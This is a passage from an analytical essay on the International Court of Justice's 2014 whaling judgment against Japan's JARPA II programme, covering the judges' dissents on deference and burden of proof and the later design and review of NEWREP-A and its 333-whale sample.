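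The Court attributed the actual take of fin and humpback whales largely, if not entirely, to politics and logistics, but it did not say the same of the programme as a whole. It repeated in its conclusion that JARPA II involved activities that "can broadly be characterized as scientific research". Japan lost because it had not shown that the research justified killing whales on the scale it planned, so the Court did not accept that the killing was "for purposes of" scientific research.

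### The three breaches

Without the exemption, the ordinary whaling rules applied to JARPA II, and the Court found that Japan had broken three of them:

- **The moratorium (paragraph 10(e)).** Japan breached it in every year in which it issued JARPA II permits, because the permits set catch limits above zero. The breach was in the permits, so it extended to the humpbacks that nobody killed.
- **The ban on factory ships (paragraph 10(d)).** This does not protect minke whales, so Japan breached it only in seasons when its ships took fin whales.
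- **The Southern Ocean sanctuary (paragraph 7(b)).** Japan's objection exempted it from the sanctuary for minke whales, so again it was in breach only in the fin whale seasons.

The International Court of Justice expressly declined to decide whether JARPA II had the attributes of commercial whaling. A second common mistake is to report that it found the programme to be commercial whaling in disguise, which is understandable because the Court announced in its press release that Japan had violated "the moratorium on commercial whaling".

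The Court did not need to decide whether Japan's whaling was commercial, because it read the three rules as covering all whaling except research and aboriginal subsistence hunting. Two of the rules do use the word "commercial", but the Court thought this was because almost all whaling outside those exceptions is commercial. It added that a narrower reading would leave undefined kinds of whaling outside the treaty, and that none of the three governments in the case had suggested such kinds existed.

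Two judges who voted with the majority disagreed with this approach for opposite reasons. Judge Bhandari wanted the Court to declare JARPA II commercial, citing its history, indefinite duration and commercial features. Judge Xue thought that flawed scientific whaling is still scientific, and that technical defects cannot make it commercial unless the Court finds bad faith.

### The votes and the order

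Twelve judges voted for the finding on Article VIII, each of the three breaches and the order against Japan. Judges Owada, Abraham, Bennouna and Yusuf voted against all of these, objecting among other things to the way the majority reviewed Japan's decision.

Japan won on one point, by thirteen votes to three. Australia had accused it of neglecting the review procedure in paragraph 30 of the Schedule, by not submitting a permit to the Scientific Committee before each season and by putting too little detail in the yearly permits. The Court held that submitting the full plan in 2005, before the first permit, was enough for a programme lasting several years, and that this matched the Committee's practice. That year, 63 of the Committee's participants had refused to review the plan until the review of JARPA was finished, but even they had not claimed that the plan broke the rules on submission.

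Judges Sebutinde, Bhandari and Charlesworth dissented on this point because they thought paragraph 30 requires real co-operation as well as paperwork. The majority partly agreed, saying that a government whose whaling has departed this far from its plan would show co-operation by considering a revised plan for the Committee to review.

The Court ordered Japan to revoke every existing JARPA II permit and to issue no more for that programme. The judgment was binding and could not be appealed. Australia had also asked for an order against any future permit for whaling that was not for purposes of scientific research. The judges saw no need for one, since every member of the Whaling Convention is already obliged not to issue such permits. They said they expected Japan to take account of their reasoning when it considered future permits.

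The order therefore left Japan free to design a new Antarctic programme and did not cover research whaling in other waters. In 2014 Japan took 90 sei whales and 25 Bryde's whales under special permit in the north-west Pacific, and 81 minke whales off its own coast.

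## Objections to the test

Eleven of the sixteen judges wrote their own opinions. The four who voted for Japan thought the majority had demanded too much of it, while several who voted against Japan found the test too vague or too lenient. Legal scholars have since criticised the test on both grounds.

### Deference to governments

One objection is that Article VIII leaves research permits to governments, so a court should intervene only when a decision is arbitrary or made in bad faith. Only two of the four dissenters made similar arguments.

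Owada (2014) went furthest in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Owada*, treating the Whaling Convention as a largely self-contained system. In this system, a government that permits research whaling provides the other members with data they need to manage the stocks, and must face criticism from the Commission and the Scientific Committee. At the 1946 drafting conference, one delegate proposed that governments should consult the Commission before issuing research permits, but the conference did not adopt this. Owada concluded that the Court could check whether Japan had followed the procedures, acted in good faith and done something generally recognisable as scientific research, but should not review the programme's design and implementation.

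Yusuf also accepted that governments have discretion, but said they may not use it for another purpose or in an "arbitrary or capricious manner". He looked for further limits in Article VIII of the treaty, paragraph 30 of its Schedule and the Annex P guidelines. None of these contains a general test of reasonableness, and he found little support for one in the Court's past cases. In *Elettronica Sicula* (1989), a case about Italy's requisition of foreign-owned property, the judges had treated "reasonable" as the opposite of "arbitrary", but only because the treaty in that case prohibited arbitrary measures.

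In his dissenting opinion, Judge Abraham (2014) rejected the argument from discretion and agreed with the majority that a court may review a government's claim that its whaling is for research. Judge Bennouna (2014), who also dissented, even accepted that a programme's design must be reasonable in relation to its objectives and that this standard is objective. Both judges objected mainly to how the majority had handled the evidence.

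| Dissenting judge | Who decides whether whaling is for research | What could have defeated Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Owada | Primarily the government | Conclusive proof of bad faith, a breach of procedure, or a programme without coherent reasoning and respectable scientific support |
| Yusuf | The government, within the treaty's limits | Arbitrary use of the power, a mainly commercial purpose, or a breach of the treaty's own requirements |
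| Abraham | Ultimately a court | Methods manifestly unsuited to the stated aims, or a manifestly excessive sample |
| Bennouna | Ultimately a court | Firm evidence of a breach, as opposed to a series of concerns |

Owada inferred too much from the events of 1946. They show that a government need not consult anyone in advance, but not that a court must accept its answer afterwards. Bennouna had a plainer explanation for the broad wording. He thought the drafters meant to regulate commercial whaling and had not considered prohibiting it. Judge Xue, who voted against Japan, argued that the exemption needs a strict reading now that there is a moratorium. Owada thought that arguments from changed attitudes to whaling amounted to changing the rules after governments had agreed to them. That is a fair objection to a strict reading, but the majority did not adopt one.

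A related complaint is that the Court did the Scientific Committee's job. Yusuf pointed out that the Committee had been willing to oppose permits before. In 1987 it asked South Korea not to issue any until it could show that killing 80 whales a year would not deplete the stock further, and in 1990 it criticised the structure of a Soviet proposal. It made no such recommendation about JARPA II, but 63 of its 195 members had refused to take part in reviewing the programme, so the lack of a recommendation is hard to read as approval. Bennouna and Owada also thought the ruling premature, because the Committee's periodic review was still under way. However, Payne records that the Court notified the Commission, the dissenters' preferred forum, of the case, and that the Commission declined to submit observations.

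Judge Keith's declaration is probably the best answer to the demand for deference. His test of coherent scientific reasoning is close to the standard that Japan had proposed, and he said that it required the programme only to be justifiable, not justified. Japan still failed this test because, according to the International Court of Justice's summary, Keith found no coherent reasoning behind the choice of lethal methods or the sample sizes, despite an extensive record of how Japan had planned the programme.

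Owada used almost the same words as Keith but reached the opposite result. He asked whether coherent reasoning and respectable scientific opinion supported the programme as a whole, whereas Keith looked for reasoning behind its central choices. A government that employs competent scientists would nearly always pass Owada's test. Keith's focus seems better, because the exemption is for killing whales and the choices he examined determine how many die.

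Yusuf's alternative would not have helped Japan as much as he supposed. Under Annex P, a proposal should include intermediary targets, reasons for not relying on non-lethal methods and, where appropriate, estimates of statistical power. A judge who applied those guidelines rigorously would have asked Japan many of the majority's questions. Yusuf was satisfied because the plan reproduced its statistical formula and listed some non-lethal work, but a list of sighting surveys does not explain why the other data required killing 850 minke whales. Judge Sebutinde also wanted the Court to rely on Annex P, and she voted against Japan. The guidelines were written after the JARPA II plan, which is the objection to both judges' approach.

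### The burden of proof

In international courts, the party that makes a claim normally has to prove it. The Court applied this rule in its 2009 judgment on navigation on the San Juan River, which New Zealand had cited about rights granted for a purpose. Costa Rica complained that Nicaragua's regulations on the river were unreasonable. The Court answered that Costa Rica had to establish the facts, not just assert generally that the regulations were unreasonable, and that Nicaragua had the primary responsibility for deciding what regulation was needed. Owada thought Japan was in the same position as Nicaragua.

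The Court looked to Japan to explain the objective basis for its permits. Judge Abraham objected that the judgment gives the impression throughout that Japan bore the burden of proof, and that the judges resolved every doubt about the sample sizes against Japan.

The comparison with the river is weaker than it looks. Nicaragua had sovereignty over the San Juan, but no country owns the whales of the Southern Ocean, and even Bennouna described them as a shared resource. Japan was also relying on an exemption, and courts often expect a party claiming one to show that it qualifies. That argument is not conclusive, because the judges disagreed about what kind of provision Article VIII is. Yusuf called it an exception to the rules on commercial whaling, while Owada thought it wrong to treat it as only an exception.

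A stronger reason for asking Japan to explain is that only Japan had the information. Australia could show that the plan gave no reason for a six-year research period for minke whales, but it could hardly prove that Japan's scientists had never had a reason. Abraham himself said he disliked rigid rules about the burden of proof and had never thought the applicant must always bear it.

Xue thought that Australia had to prove that JARPA II did not involve scientific research, but that Japan had to explain how it had calculated its sample sizes, however technical the subject. This division of the burden is sensible and fits the result, since Japan won on whether JARPA II involved research and lost on its sample sizes.

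The majority never explained its approach to the burden of proof. In a 2015 exchange on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, James Harrison suggested reasons why the Court might have reversed the burden. A reply called them sound but speculative, because they do not appear in the judgment. The criticism is fair, since a government reading the judgment can see that it will have to explain its permits, but not whether this follows from the exemption, from its control of the evidence or from its duty to co-operate with the Commission.

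### Good faith and accumulated doubts

The dispute about proof is more serious because it involves Japan's good faith. Yusuf cited the 1957 *Lac Lanoux* arbitration between France and Spain for the principle that nobody may presume a state's bad faith. He and Abraham both thought the majority had implicitly accused Japan of bad faith. They reasoned that if a government presents its whaling as research and a court rules that it is not for purposes of research, the court must think the government was pretending.

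But a government, like the forester in the invented case, can be sincere and still fail the majority's test. The judges made this less clear when they said that the evidence gave weight to Australia's theory about Japan's real priority. They did not need that remark, and it gave the dissenters some reason to think that motive mattered after all.

Abraham's main criticism of the evidence was that "doubts are not proof". Bennouna called the majority's approach "impressionistic" and said that a series of concerns cannot add up to certainty. Whether they are right depends largely on who had to prove what. Unresolved doubts about the sample sizes would not be enough if Australia had to prove that the whaling served some other purpose, but they would defeat Japan's case if Japan had to show a reasonable basis for those sizes. This objection is therefore less separate from the one about the burden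 of proof than it seems.

Another difficulty with adding up the concerns is that several of them came from the same source, a thin research plan. In it, Japan's scientists failed to include a study of non-lethal methods or to explain the research period and the rates of change. Treating these three omissions as independent signs of a non-scientific purpose partly counts one fact three times. The evidence from the catches and from Japan's own expert was more independent.

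Bennouna argued that, because the majority treated the shortfall in catches as a reason for doubt, Japan would have looked more scientific if it had killed every whale in its plan. That would be odd, since the majority also wanted Japan to consider killing fewer. But meeting the target would have removed only one piece of evidence against Japan, and the target would still have been unexplained. Japan could also have removed the doubt raised by the shortfall by lowering the target.

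He also noted that JARPA II had killed few minke whales, 3,264 by his count, compared with a population of between 338,000 and 1,486,000. That is less than 1 per cent of even the lowest estimate. This does not help show that the research needed that many whales, though it would be a good answer to a claim that Japan was depleting the stock.

### Research that is not for research

The majority held that JARPA II involved scientific research but that the killing was not "for purposes of" it. Judge Owada called this distinction artificial, and Judge Yusuf joked that the programme must have come to involve research by serendipity. Judge Abraham thought the majority had misread the ordinary meaning of "for purposes of". He argued that the phrase describes what someone is trying to achieve, so a court has to look for the real aim, which may differ from the stated one, and that a badly chosen method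 does not change that aim.

Abraham is right about how people usually speak, but his own test also allows that a real research programme can include killing that is not for research. He accepted that a sample might be manifestly larger than the research needed, and that the excess would then serve a non-scientific purpose. He and the majority differed over how obvious the excess has to be and who has to show it.

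Abraham's other ground for ruling against a government was that its methods were manifestly unsuited to its stated aims. The fin whale sample seems to come close to meeting that standard. Abraham noted that Walløe, the expert whose evidence he admired most, considered the sample too small to give significant results. He described Walløe's criticisms of the programme as minor and did not ask whether a sample of fifty whales a year could achieve the plan's stated aims.

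He also suggested that if only part of a catch is excessive, only that part should lose the exemption. The Court instead ordered Japan to revoke the permits entirely. Xue would have preferred to let Japan correct the programme's flaws during the Scientific Committee's review. The majority could not easily have reduced the permitted catch to a lawful size, because it had declined to say what size would be reasonable.

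### Judges and statistics

The Court said that it would not judge the scientific merit of JARPA II's objectives, but it examined the programme's research periods, rates of change and sample sizes at length. Owada objected that if "reasonable" has a legal meaning, the treaty leaves the matter primarily to the government's good faith. If it has a scientific meaning, he argued, a court cannot apply it without assessing the science, which judges are not qualified to do.

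A third possibility is to check whether a plan is internally consistent. A judge can see, without taking a view on the science, that scientists who calculate that they need 131 fin whales but settle on 50 should explain the difference. The same is true if they plan to compare three species using data gathered over periods of different lengths. In both cases, the judges noticed that the plan did not meet the scientists' own standard.

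Asking for a missing reason demands only slightly more of judges. They could see that the plan gave no reason for choosing six years without knowing whether that was the right period. But since no research plan explains everything, they had to decide which choices were important enough to need a reason. The pregnancy table made that fairly easy, because it showed how much depended on the length of the study.

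At other points the majority came closer to making scientific judgments, as when it called the fin and humpback samples too small to be statistically useful, or found JARPA and JARPA II too similar for their differences to explain the larger catch. Bennouna thought comparing the two programmes had replaced the test the Court had announced. His objection had some merit, because the question was whether the new sample suited the new objectives, and comparing it with the old sample could not settle that. The comparison was still relevant, since Japan had defended the increase by saying the new programme was different.

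Yusuf asked how the majority could find the samples larger than was reasonable without saying what a reasonable sample would be. The majority could still object that Japan had not explained its numbers, just as an auditor can reject an expense claim that has no receipts without knowing what the trip should have cost. But the majority also suggested that the targets really were too large, which takes more than a missing explanation to show. For that, it relied on a standard from Japan itself, which had said that much smaller catches could still give meaningful results. However, as the earlier calculation showed, a smaller catch can be useful without making the original target excessive.

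The distinction between consistency and merit is sound, and most of the important findings concern consistency. The judges would have been less open to criticism if they had relied on those findings alone.

### What the experts contributed

Payne notes that some of the Court's own judges, among others, had sharply criticised its handling of science in an earlier case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay. In the whaling case, the Court followed a strict timetable. Australia and Japan had to name their experts by 28 December 2012 and then had a month to comment on each other's choices. The experts' written statements followed within two and a half months, and each side had about another month to respond. At the hearings, the judges and lawyers for both sides questioned the three scientists.

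An expert chosen by one side has an obvious bias, but this can make concessions under cross-examination more credible. When Mangel criticised JARPA II, the judges had to allow for Australia having called him. Japan had called Walløe, so it could hardly dismiss him as hostile when he criticised the fin whale proposal and Japan's explanation of its sample sizes. The Court could rely on his concessions on several points, so it did not have to decide which scientist was better.

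Abraham thought the majority treated Walløe unfairly by using his criticisms of the programme while giving little weight to his general support for it. In Abraham's view, Walløe's willingness to criticise the programme made his support more credible. Walløe had testified that JARPA II provided critical information about changes in the Antarctic ecosystem. He had also calculated for himself that detecting a change in age at maturity over six years would take about 900 minke whales.

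That figure is close to Japan's target of 850 and is the best evidence that the target had some scientific basis. But the plan gave 1,288 for age at maturity, so Walløe had presumably assumed a different rate of change or risk of error. Without his calculations, nobody could tell whether he had confirmed the planners' reasoning or reached a similar total in a different way. Abraham was right that Walløe's evidence deserved weight on whether JARPA II was research, but Japan had already won that point.

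The Court could have appointed its own expert under Article 50 of its Statute but chose not to. A neutral statistician could have checked Walløe's figures, worked out how much accuracy a smaller sample would lose, and perhaps kept the judges from making their doubtful remark about the fin and humpback samples. But judges who lack scientific training may simply adopt the conclusions of an expert they have appointed, which leaves the expert to decide whether the programme was reasonable. The trade panel in the beef hormone dispute had much the same problem. It might also have been hard to find a whale biologist whom both sides considered neutral.

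An appointed expert would have helped with the statistics, but only the scientists who designed the programme could have told the Court why Japan chose a sample size of 850, and Japan did not call them.

### Objectives written to fit the catch

Others make the opposite criticism, that the test is too lenient because it takes the stated objectives as given. In *The ICJ Whaling Case*, Gogarty and Lawrence (2017) argue that the Court took a narrow approach by assessing Japan's programme against the programme's own objectives, and so missed an opportunity to define scientific research. *Conceptions and (Mis)conceptions of Science in International Treaties* likewise faults the Court for calling the programme scientific without defining the term.

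The pregnancy table shows the practical danger that a state could avoid justifying its sample size by writing design choices into its objectives. Japan's stated objective was to monitor the ecosystem, and its scientists chose the rate of change to detect and the research period as part of the design, so the judges could ask for reasons for those choices. Suppose Japan had instead made it an objective to detect a fall of 1.3 points a year in the pregnancy rate within six years. By the plan's own method, that would take roughly 850 minke whales a year, and that sample size would follow from an objective whose merit the Court had declined to judge.

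The test does make it harder for a sponsor to justify a large catch by setting an ambitious objective. The sponsor is committed to carrying out that objective, so missed targets become harder to excuse. Its objectives must also fit together, a requirement the ecosystem model failed, and it must still consider non-lethal methods. The Scientific Committee can say publicly that nobody needs such precise results. These obstacles would discourage a sponsor that found whaling a burden, but they would do much less to stop one that wanted the whales, since a demanding target gives it a reason to catch more.

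Some of the judges who voted against Japan wanted stricter tests. The International Court of Justice's summaries of their opinions describe several:

- Judge Charlesworth would have allowed killing only where it was essential to the research objectives, relying on resolutions that the Commission had adopted by consensus and on the precautionary approach.
- Sebutinde wanted the Court to state its criteria. Among other things, a programme would need defined objectives and appropriate methods, must not endanger the stocks, and could kill whales only to the extent necessary for its stated goals.
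- Xue wanted a closer look at funding. She thought that a sample size dictated by the need to raise money could not be reasonable or for purposes of research.

Charlesworth's and Sebutinde's tests would probably have reduced the number of whales killed, but they don't close the loophole. If the objective is to detect a fall of 1.3 points in six years, killing about 850 whales may well be necessary and essential to it. Xue's approach could catch a sponsor who wrote the objective to raise money, if someone could prove that motive. Judge Greenwood, who agreed with the majority's reasoning, asked only that the numbers be sufficiently related to the objectives, which leaves the same loophole.

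Judge Cançado Trindade voted with the majority but wished that it had developed certain points further (*Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade*). After questioning the experts, he had the impression that there were no general criteria for how many whales a programme might kill, or for how long. Citing the philosopher Karl Popper, he observed that scientific knowledge always remains uncertain. If uncertainty alone could justify more killing, research whaling would never have to end. He also objected that JARPA II did not seem to be "genuinely and solely" motivated by research. The word "solely" does not appear in Article VIII, and few government programmes would meet that standard. His point about uncertainty is a good one, though, because researchers can always look for a smaller change, which would require killing more whales.

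To close the loophole, a court would have to ask whether an objective is worth pursuing or whether the sponsor really holds it. Asking whether it is worth pursuing would draw judges into the scientific and policy disputes that the majority tried to avoid. Mangel's definition of research, which the Court rejected, would have required judges to assess an objective's worth.

Abraham's approach comes closer to asking whether the sponsor really holds the objective. His search for a government's real aims could in principle expose an objective written to fit a catch, which the majority's test might miss. But he also applied a strong presumption of good faith, and a carefully written plan would rarely contain the evidence needed to overcome it. A court could apply the majority's test to the numbers and still consider evidence that the objectives were a sham, such as drafts that set the catch before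 the objectives. No judge proposed quite that combination, and Australia had no such drafts from JARPA II. Japan's scientists later designed NEWREP-A knowing which explanations the Court had looked for and not found.

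## The redesigned programme, NEWREP-A

Eighteen days after the judgment, Japan's fisheries minister promised to follow an "internationally open and highly transparent process" in planning further research whaling. Japanese ships killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. Two vessels spent 32 days counting whales there instead, as Matsuoka, Tsunekawa and colleagues report in *Cruise report of the 2014/15 Japanese dedicated whale sighting survey*. By then Japan had sent the Scientific Committee a draft of its New Scientific Whale Research Program in the Antarctic Ocean, or NEWREP-A. It finished the plan in 2015 and began whaling again in the 2015/16 season.

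At the Committee's 2015 meeting, somebody asked whether Japan now had a working definition of "scientific purposes". Morishita, speaking for Japan, said that the government had not developed one, but that it took the phrase to mean that a programme met the conditions in the Court's judgment.

### A plan written around the seven elements

The Government of Japan's *Research Plan for New Scientific Whale Research Program in the Antarctic Ocean* quotes the judgment at length and then responds to the Court's seven elements in turn.

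| Element | Japan's response in the final plan |
|---|---|
| Use of lethal methods | A review of ways to tell a whale's age, and trials of biopsies, tags and DNA tests |
| Scale of the killing | 333 Antarctic minke whales a year and no other species |
| Choice of sample size | One calculation, using the age at which females mature |
| Targets compared with catches | A backup plan for disrupted seasons |
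| Time frame | Twelve years, with interim targets and a review after six |
| Scientific output | More papers in outside journals, and access to data for other scientists |
| Co-ordination | Krill research with scientists from the international commission that manages Antarctic fisheries, and work with Japanese institutes |

Japan cut its minke target by more than 60 per cent, but the new target was only about a quarter below JARPA II's actual average catch of about 450 minke whales a season. Japan would study fin and humpback whales through photographs and biopsies. This resolved two of the Court's complaints, that samples were too small to be useful and that research periods did not match.

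The backup plan addressed a problem with JARPA II, which had missed its targets in some years without Japan changing anything in response. If activists or the weather disrupted a season, the crews would stop killing whales at once and continue the non-lethal work where they could. After consulting the Scientific Committee, Japan might then add the missing whales to later samples or extend the programme, and its statisticians would try to correct for gaps in the data. This is an improvement, but it treats a shortfall mainly as something to make up later, while the Court had also wondered whether the smaller catch might have been enough.

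The response on co-ordination was weaker. Japan welcomed foreign scientists on its ships provided that they paid for their own travel, board and insurance.

### Why the plan still called for dead whales

NEWREP-A had two main objectives. The first was to improve the biological information needed to apply the Revised Management Procedure to Antarctic minke whales, and the second was to build models of the Antarctic ecosystem.

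The planners settled on age as the information they were least likely to get from a living whale, after considering whether they could get it any other way. A model called statistical catch-at-age analysis uses the ages of caught whales to estimate how many young whales joined the population each year and how many whales died. The planners believed that better estimates would improve the simulations the Scientific Committee uses to test catch limits.

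The planners of NEWREP-A considered several ways of finding a whale's age. Researchers can estimate age from a skin biopsy by measuring DNA methylation, chemical marks that change as an animal gets older. Other scientists had tried this on humpback whales with a typical error of about three years, which the planners thought too imprecise for their model, and nobody had yet calibrated the method for minke whales. Changes in the lens of the eye also record age, but collecting a lens means killing the whale. The remaining option was ear plugs, which Japan had used for more than 25 years.

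This analysis goes far beyond the two short paragraphs in the JARPA II plan, and it is the kind the Court had asked for, since the planners named the alternatives and gave reasons for rejecting them. The argument shows that in 2015, ages precise enough for the model could be obtained only from dead whales. It does not show whether managing minke whales required those ages, a question on which the reviewers spent much of their time.

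### Where 333 came from

The planners derived the whole sample from one quantity, the age at which half of female minke whales are sexually mature. An appendix to the plan sets out the calculation, which runs as follows:

1. Use whales from JARPA and JARPA II to estimate how fast this age has been changing.
2. Choose the size of change that the new programme should be able to detect.
3. Simulate twelve years of research with different numbers of females, and see how often the change shows up.
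4. Work out how many whales the ships must kill at random to obtain that many suitable females.

For the first step, the scientists fitted a standard curve to the records of whales born between 1980 and 2000. In its simplest version it reads:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α + βt + γa

Here p is the chance that a female of age a, born in year t, is mature, and α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the data. Half the females are mature when the left side is zero, which happens at age −(α + βt) ÷ γ. So the age at maturity shifts by −β ÷ γ from one birth year to the next.

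In the western part of the research area, the estimates ranged from 0.038 to 0.076 years per year, meaning that whales were maturing slightly later. In the eastern part, the estimates were negative but too uncertain to show a trend. The planners suggested that mixing between two stocks and changing ice conditions had made the eastern data harder to interpret.

For the second step, they chose a main target of 0.1 years per year. As in the JARPA II plan, this was half the rate at which the age had once fallen, because they expected any reversal to begin slowly. They also tested 0.075, close to the highest recent estimate, and 0.05 for reference.

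The simulations used only females aged 4 to 13, because other ages provide almost no information about when whales mature. Under the planners' assumed values, fewer than 1 per cent of four-year-olds and practically all thirteen-year-olds are mature. The planners generated 1,000 artificial data sets for each scenario. With 50 females in this age range a year and the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, they detected a shift of 0.1 more than 90 per cent of the time and a shift of 0.075 nearly 80 per cent of the time, but would probably miss a shift of 0.05.

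Females of those ages had made up between 10 and 19 per cent of earlier western catches, with an average of 15 per cent. The last step is therefore a division:

50 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 333

About 283 of the whales killed each year would fall outside the group the calculation concerns. Researchers would still use their ages in the population model and their stomachs in the ecosystem research, but neither use determined how many whales would be killed.

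### How well the number holds up

An outsider can follow this calculation from start to finish, which nobody could do with JARPA II's figure of 850 minke whales a year. The planners also explained why they chose that size of change and showed the effect of choosing a smaller or larger one. For the same change of 0.1, the JARPA II plan had called for 1,288 minke whales a year over six years. Much of the reduction comes from using a twelve-year period, a choice the judges had wondered about.

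Some of the steps are weak. Four of the five western estimates lie between 0.038 and 0.044, and only the most flexible version of the model gives 0.076. If the true shift is about 0.04, a sample designed to detect 0.1 will usually miss it. By the inverse-square rule, detecting it with the same confidence would take roughly 300 suitable females, or more than 2,000 whales a year. The planners argued that such a slow change might not be urgent to detect within twelve years. That is sensible, because a monitoring programme need only detect changes big enough to matter, but the planners then have to show that changes start to matter at 0.1.

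The plan also describes all the western estimates as significant, but one of them is only about 1.6 times its standard error, below the usual two-sided threshold.

The final division is also sensitive to the share of the catch assumed to be females of the right age. The result would have been 500 whales if that share were 10 per cent, as in one earlier season, and 263 if it were 19 per cent. The planners also applied a number calculated from western whales to the eastern stock, whose age at maturity seemed, if anything, to be moving in the opposite direction. They argued that two closely related stocks were unlikely to respond very differently to the same conditions.

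None of this suggests that anyone rigged the figure. Someone who wanted as many whales as possible could have picked the slower trend and justified a much larger catch. But 333 depends on judgments about what is worth detecting, just as 850 did, although this time the planners wrote most of those judgments down.

The planners were equally open that the ecosystem objective had produced no sample size. They had tried to calculate one by simulation but gave up because the models contained too many uncertain quantities and the index of how well minke whales were feeding had little influence on the results. They therefore could not tell what difference a larger or smaller sample would make. Japan had used ecosystem modelling to justify doubling the catch under JARPA II, but under NEWREP-A the modellers would use whatever the age research supplied.

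This candour left Japan with only the first objective to justify the number of whales killed. If the whales' ages turned out to be unnecessary, or could be obtained from a biopsy, Japan would have no calculation to support any catch.

### The expert panel

A panel of ten met in Tokyo in February 2015 to review the draft. The International Whaling Commission (2015) had explained beforehand that Annex P required the selection of panel members to ensure balance and relevant expertise. Five were current members of the Scientific Committee, three had never taken part in its work, one rarely did, and the tenth was the Commission's head of science. The chair, Palka, later summarised the panel's findings for the Committee, whose report appears in the Australian Senate Standing Committee on Environment and Communications' *Answers to questions on notice* (2016).

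The panel said its task was not to condemn or approve research whaling in general. It found the first objective important for conservation and management, and the second an important area of research. It also agreed that killing 333 whales a year, alternating between the two halves of the research area, would not harm the stocks.

The expert panel concluded that the proposal "did not demonstrate the need for lethal sampling". It could not tell from the information Japan had supplied whether the need existed. Japan wanted more precise biological data to manage whales better, but the most important gap in its proposal was the lack of any estimate of how much management would improve. Without that estimate, nobody could say whether the programme would achieve its objective, or how many whales it needed to sample, with either lethal or non-lethal methods.

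The panel welcomed the attempt to calculate a sample size but thought the assumptions made the estimate too low, "perhaps considerably". It also noted that Japan had not directly linked detecting a change in the age at maturity to improving conservation.

The panel made 29 recommendations, ranging from the design of krill surveys to a proper field trial of biopsies, and said that Japan should complete them before anyone reached a final conclusion on lethal methods and sample sizes. Scientists could do the analyses with existing samples and new non-lethal work. The panel recognised the value of a long, unbroken data series but thought that a gap of two or three years would not seriously affect the monitoring of change.

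### Japan's reply

Japan did not accept the delay. The Government of Japan's *Proponents' preliminary response to the Report of the Expert Panel* sorted the recommendations into 13 that concerned the need to kill whales or the sample size and 16 that did not. It gave priority to five of the 13 and said Japan's scientists could address many of the others while the programme was running.

They had some basis for this, because the panel itself had labelled each recommendation by purpose, and more than half did not concern lethal methods or sample size. It is hard to see why Japan had to finish all of them, including those about krill surveys, before anyone could judge the case for killing whales to collect their ear plugs.

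The reply also set four conditions that a non-lethal method must meet before it could replace a lethal one:

- It has to provide the same data, such as age.
- It has to provide enough data for statistical analysis.
- The data have to be good enough, for example in accuracy.
- The cost has to be "realistic and reasonable".

Each condition is fair on its own, since a method that fails any of them may well be useless, but together they put the whole burden of proof on the non-lethal alternative. Japan did not ask in the same way whether the lethal method gave data good enough to improve management, which was the panel's main question. The cost condition is also vague. The final plan adds that even a method with the same quality and accuracy might not reduce the catch if it cost too much, but the cost comparison depends heavily on whether it includes income from whale meat.

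Japan's broader complaint was that the panel seemed to want proof that no non-lethal technique, present or future, could work. Japan preferred to judge by current knowledge, start killing whales if nothing else was feasible, and keep testing alternatives while it did so. This position is legally sound, because the Court had refused to limit killing to a last resort, but it is less convincing as an account of what the panel wanted. Much of that was analysis of data Japan already had, and the panel had given a timeframe in years for the work rather than asking Japan to wait indefinitely for better technology.

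The reply quoted several passages in which the panel seemed to agree with Japan, including one that said the usual ways of obtaining the model's data require dead whales. At the Committee's meeting, a scientist named Brierley warned that these passages described what lethal methods could provide and did not mean that the panel had found a demonstrated need for them.

### A divided Committee

The full Scientific Committee met in San Diego in May and June 2015. By then Japan's scientists had run some of the extra analyses, which a small working group examined. The group found substantial progress, but essentially none of the work was final. The preliminary results indicated that age data would reduce uncertainty about how many young whales would join the population. Whether this would lead to substantially better management was "yet to be demonstrated".

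In the new simulations, the chance of detecting a change in the age at maturity was slightly lower than the original figure. Japan's scientists still considered an annual sample of 333 whales adequate. The working group disagreed because the simulations left out several sources of random variation. It thought larger samples were needed to reach the intended level of certainty.

The Committee could not agree on most other points, and its report sets the views of "some members" against those of "other members". The critics' best argument, about the purpose of the age data, was that Japan's own model showed that changes in the age at maturity had very little effect on its estimate of the sustainable catch rate. The panel had also thought that tracking those changes was unlikely to make such estimates more accurate. Japan had calculated the figure of 333 in order to track them, so both points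 weakened the connection between that number and the first objective.

The defenders replied that scientists who manage fish stocks collect age data almost everywhere, regard assessments that use it as superior, and would hardly spend so much on it if it were not valuable. They added that ages show how strong each year's generation is, which might reveal the effects of climate change. Both are good reasons to want age data, and Japan's preliminary results give the second some support. But they support a different calculation, one that starts from how precisely researchers need to know the strength of each generation.

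Outside the meeting, 500 scientists in 30 countries had urged rejection of the proposal in a letter. Some Committee members concluded that Japan should not start killing whales in 2015/16. Others argued against waiting because delay would make estimates for generations of whales already alive less precise. The Committee agreed that NEWREP-A had clearer objectives than JARPA II, and that it could not determine whether non-lethal methods would be enough until researchers had carried out the recommended experiments.

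*Result of the International Whaling Commission’s Scientific Committee (SC) review* (2015), the official account by Japan's Fisheries Agency and Ministry of Foreign Affairs, leads with the finding of substantial progress. The ministry's separate table, *Main items pointed out by the IWC’s Scientific Committee (SC)*, is more balanced. It acknowledges that Japan still had to evaluate how much lethal sampling would improve management, and promises further simulations.

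### Catches and non-lethal trials

The fleet sailed for the 2015/16 season without waiting for the outstanding work. The Institute of Cetacean Research's *NEWREP-A (New Scientific Whale Research Program in the Antarctic Ocean)* gives a catch of 333 minke whales in each of four seasons, 1,332 in all. Unlike JARPA II, the programme met its target every season.

Two seasons into the programme, Pastene, Kitakado and Tamura reported on the trials of non-lethal methods in *Progress report of the work conducted in response to NEWREP-A research recommendations*. They found that attempts to take a biopsy succeeded significantly less often than attempts to kill a whale. This supports what Walløe had told the Court about minke whales, but it does not show how many samples a well-equipped biopsy team could collect.

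The same question had already come up in similar trials in the North Pacific. Clapham, a member of the Scientific Committee, said that in his experience small boats launched from a mother ship gave better results, and that air rifles worked better than crossbows. Japan's scientists answered that small boats were hard to use safely in rough open water. For NEWREP-A, they planned in principle to use the same sampling approach for biopsies as for killing. The panel had asked them to mimic the lethal sampling, and doing so allows a clean comparison, but it tests biopsies under conditions chosen to suit killing.

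For the DNA method, the scientists took 100 samples from whales whose ear plugs had been easy to read. They measured methylation at seven sites on the DNA and compared the level at each site with the whale's age. The individual sites tracked age less closely than they had in humpbacks. These weak early results do not show that the method failed, because the next step was to combine the sites, which could well improve the estimate.

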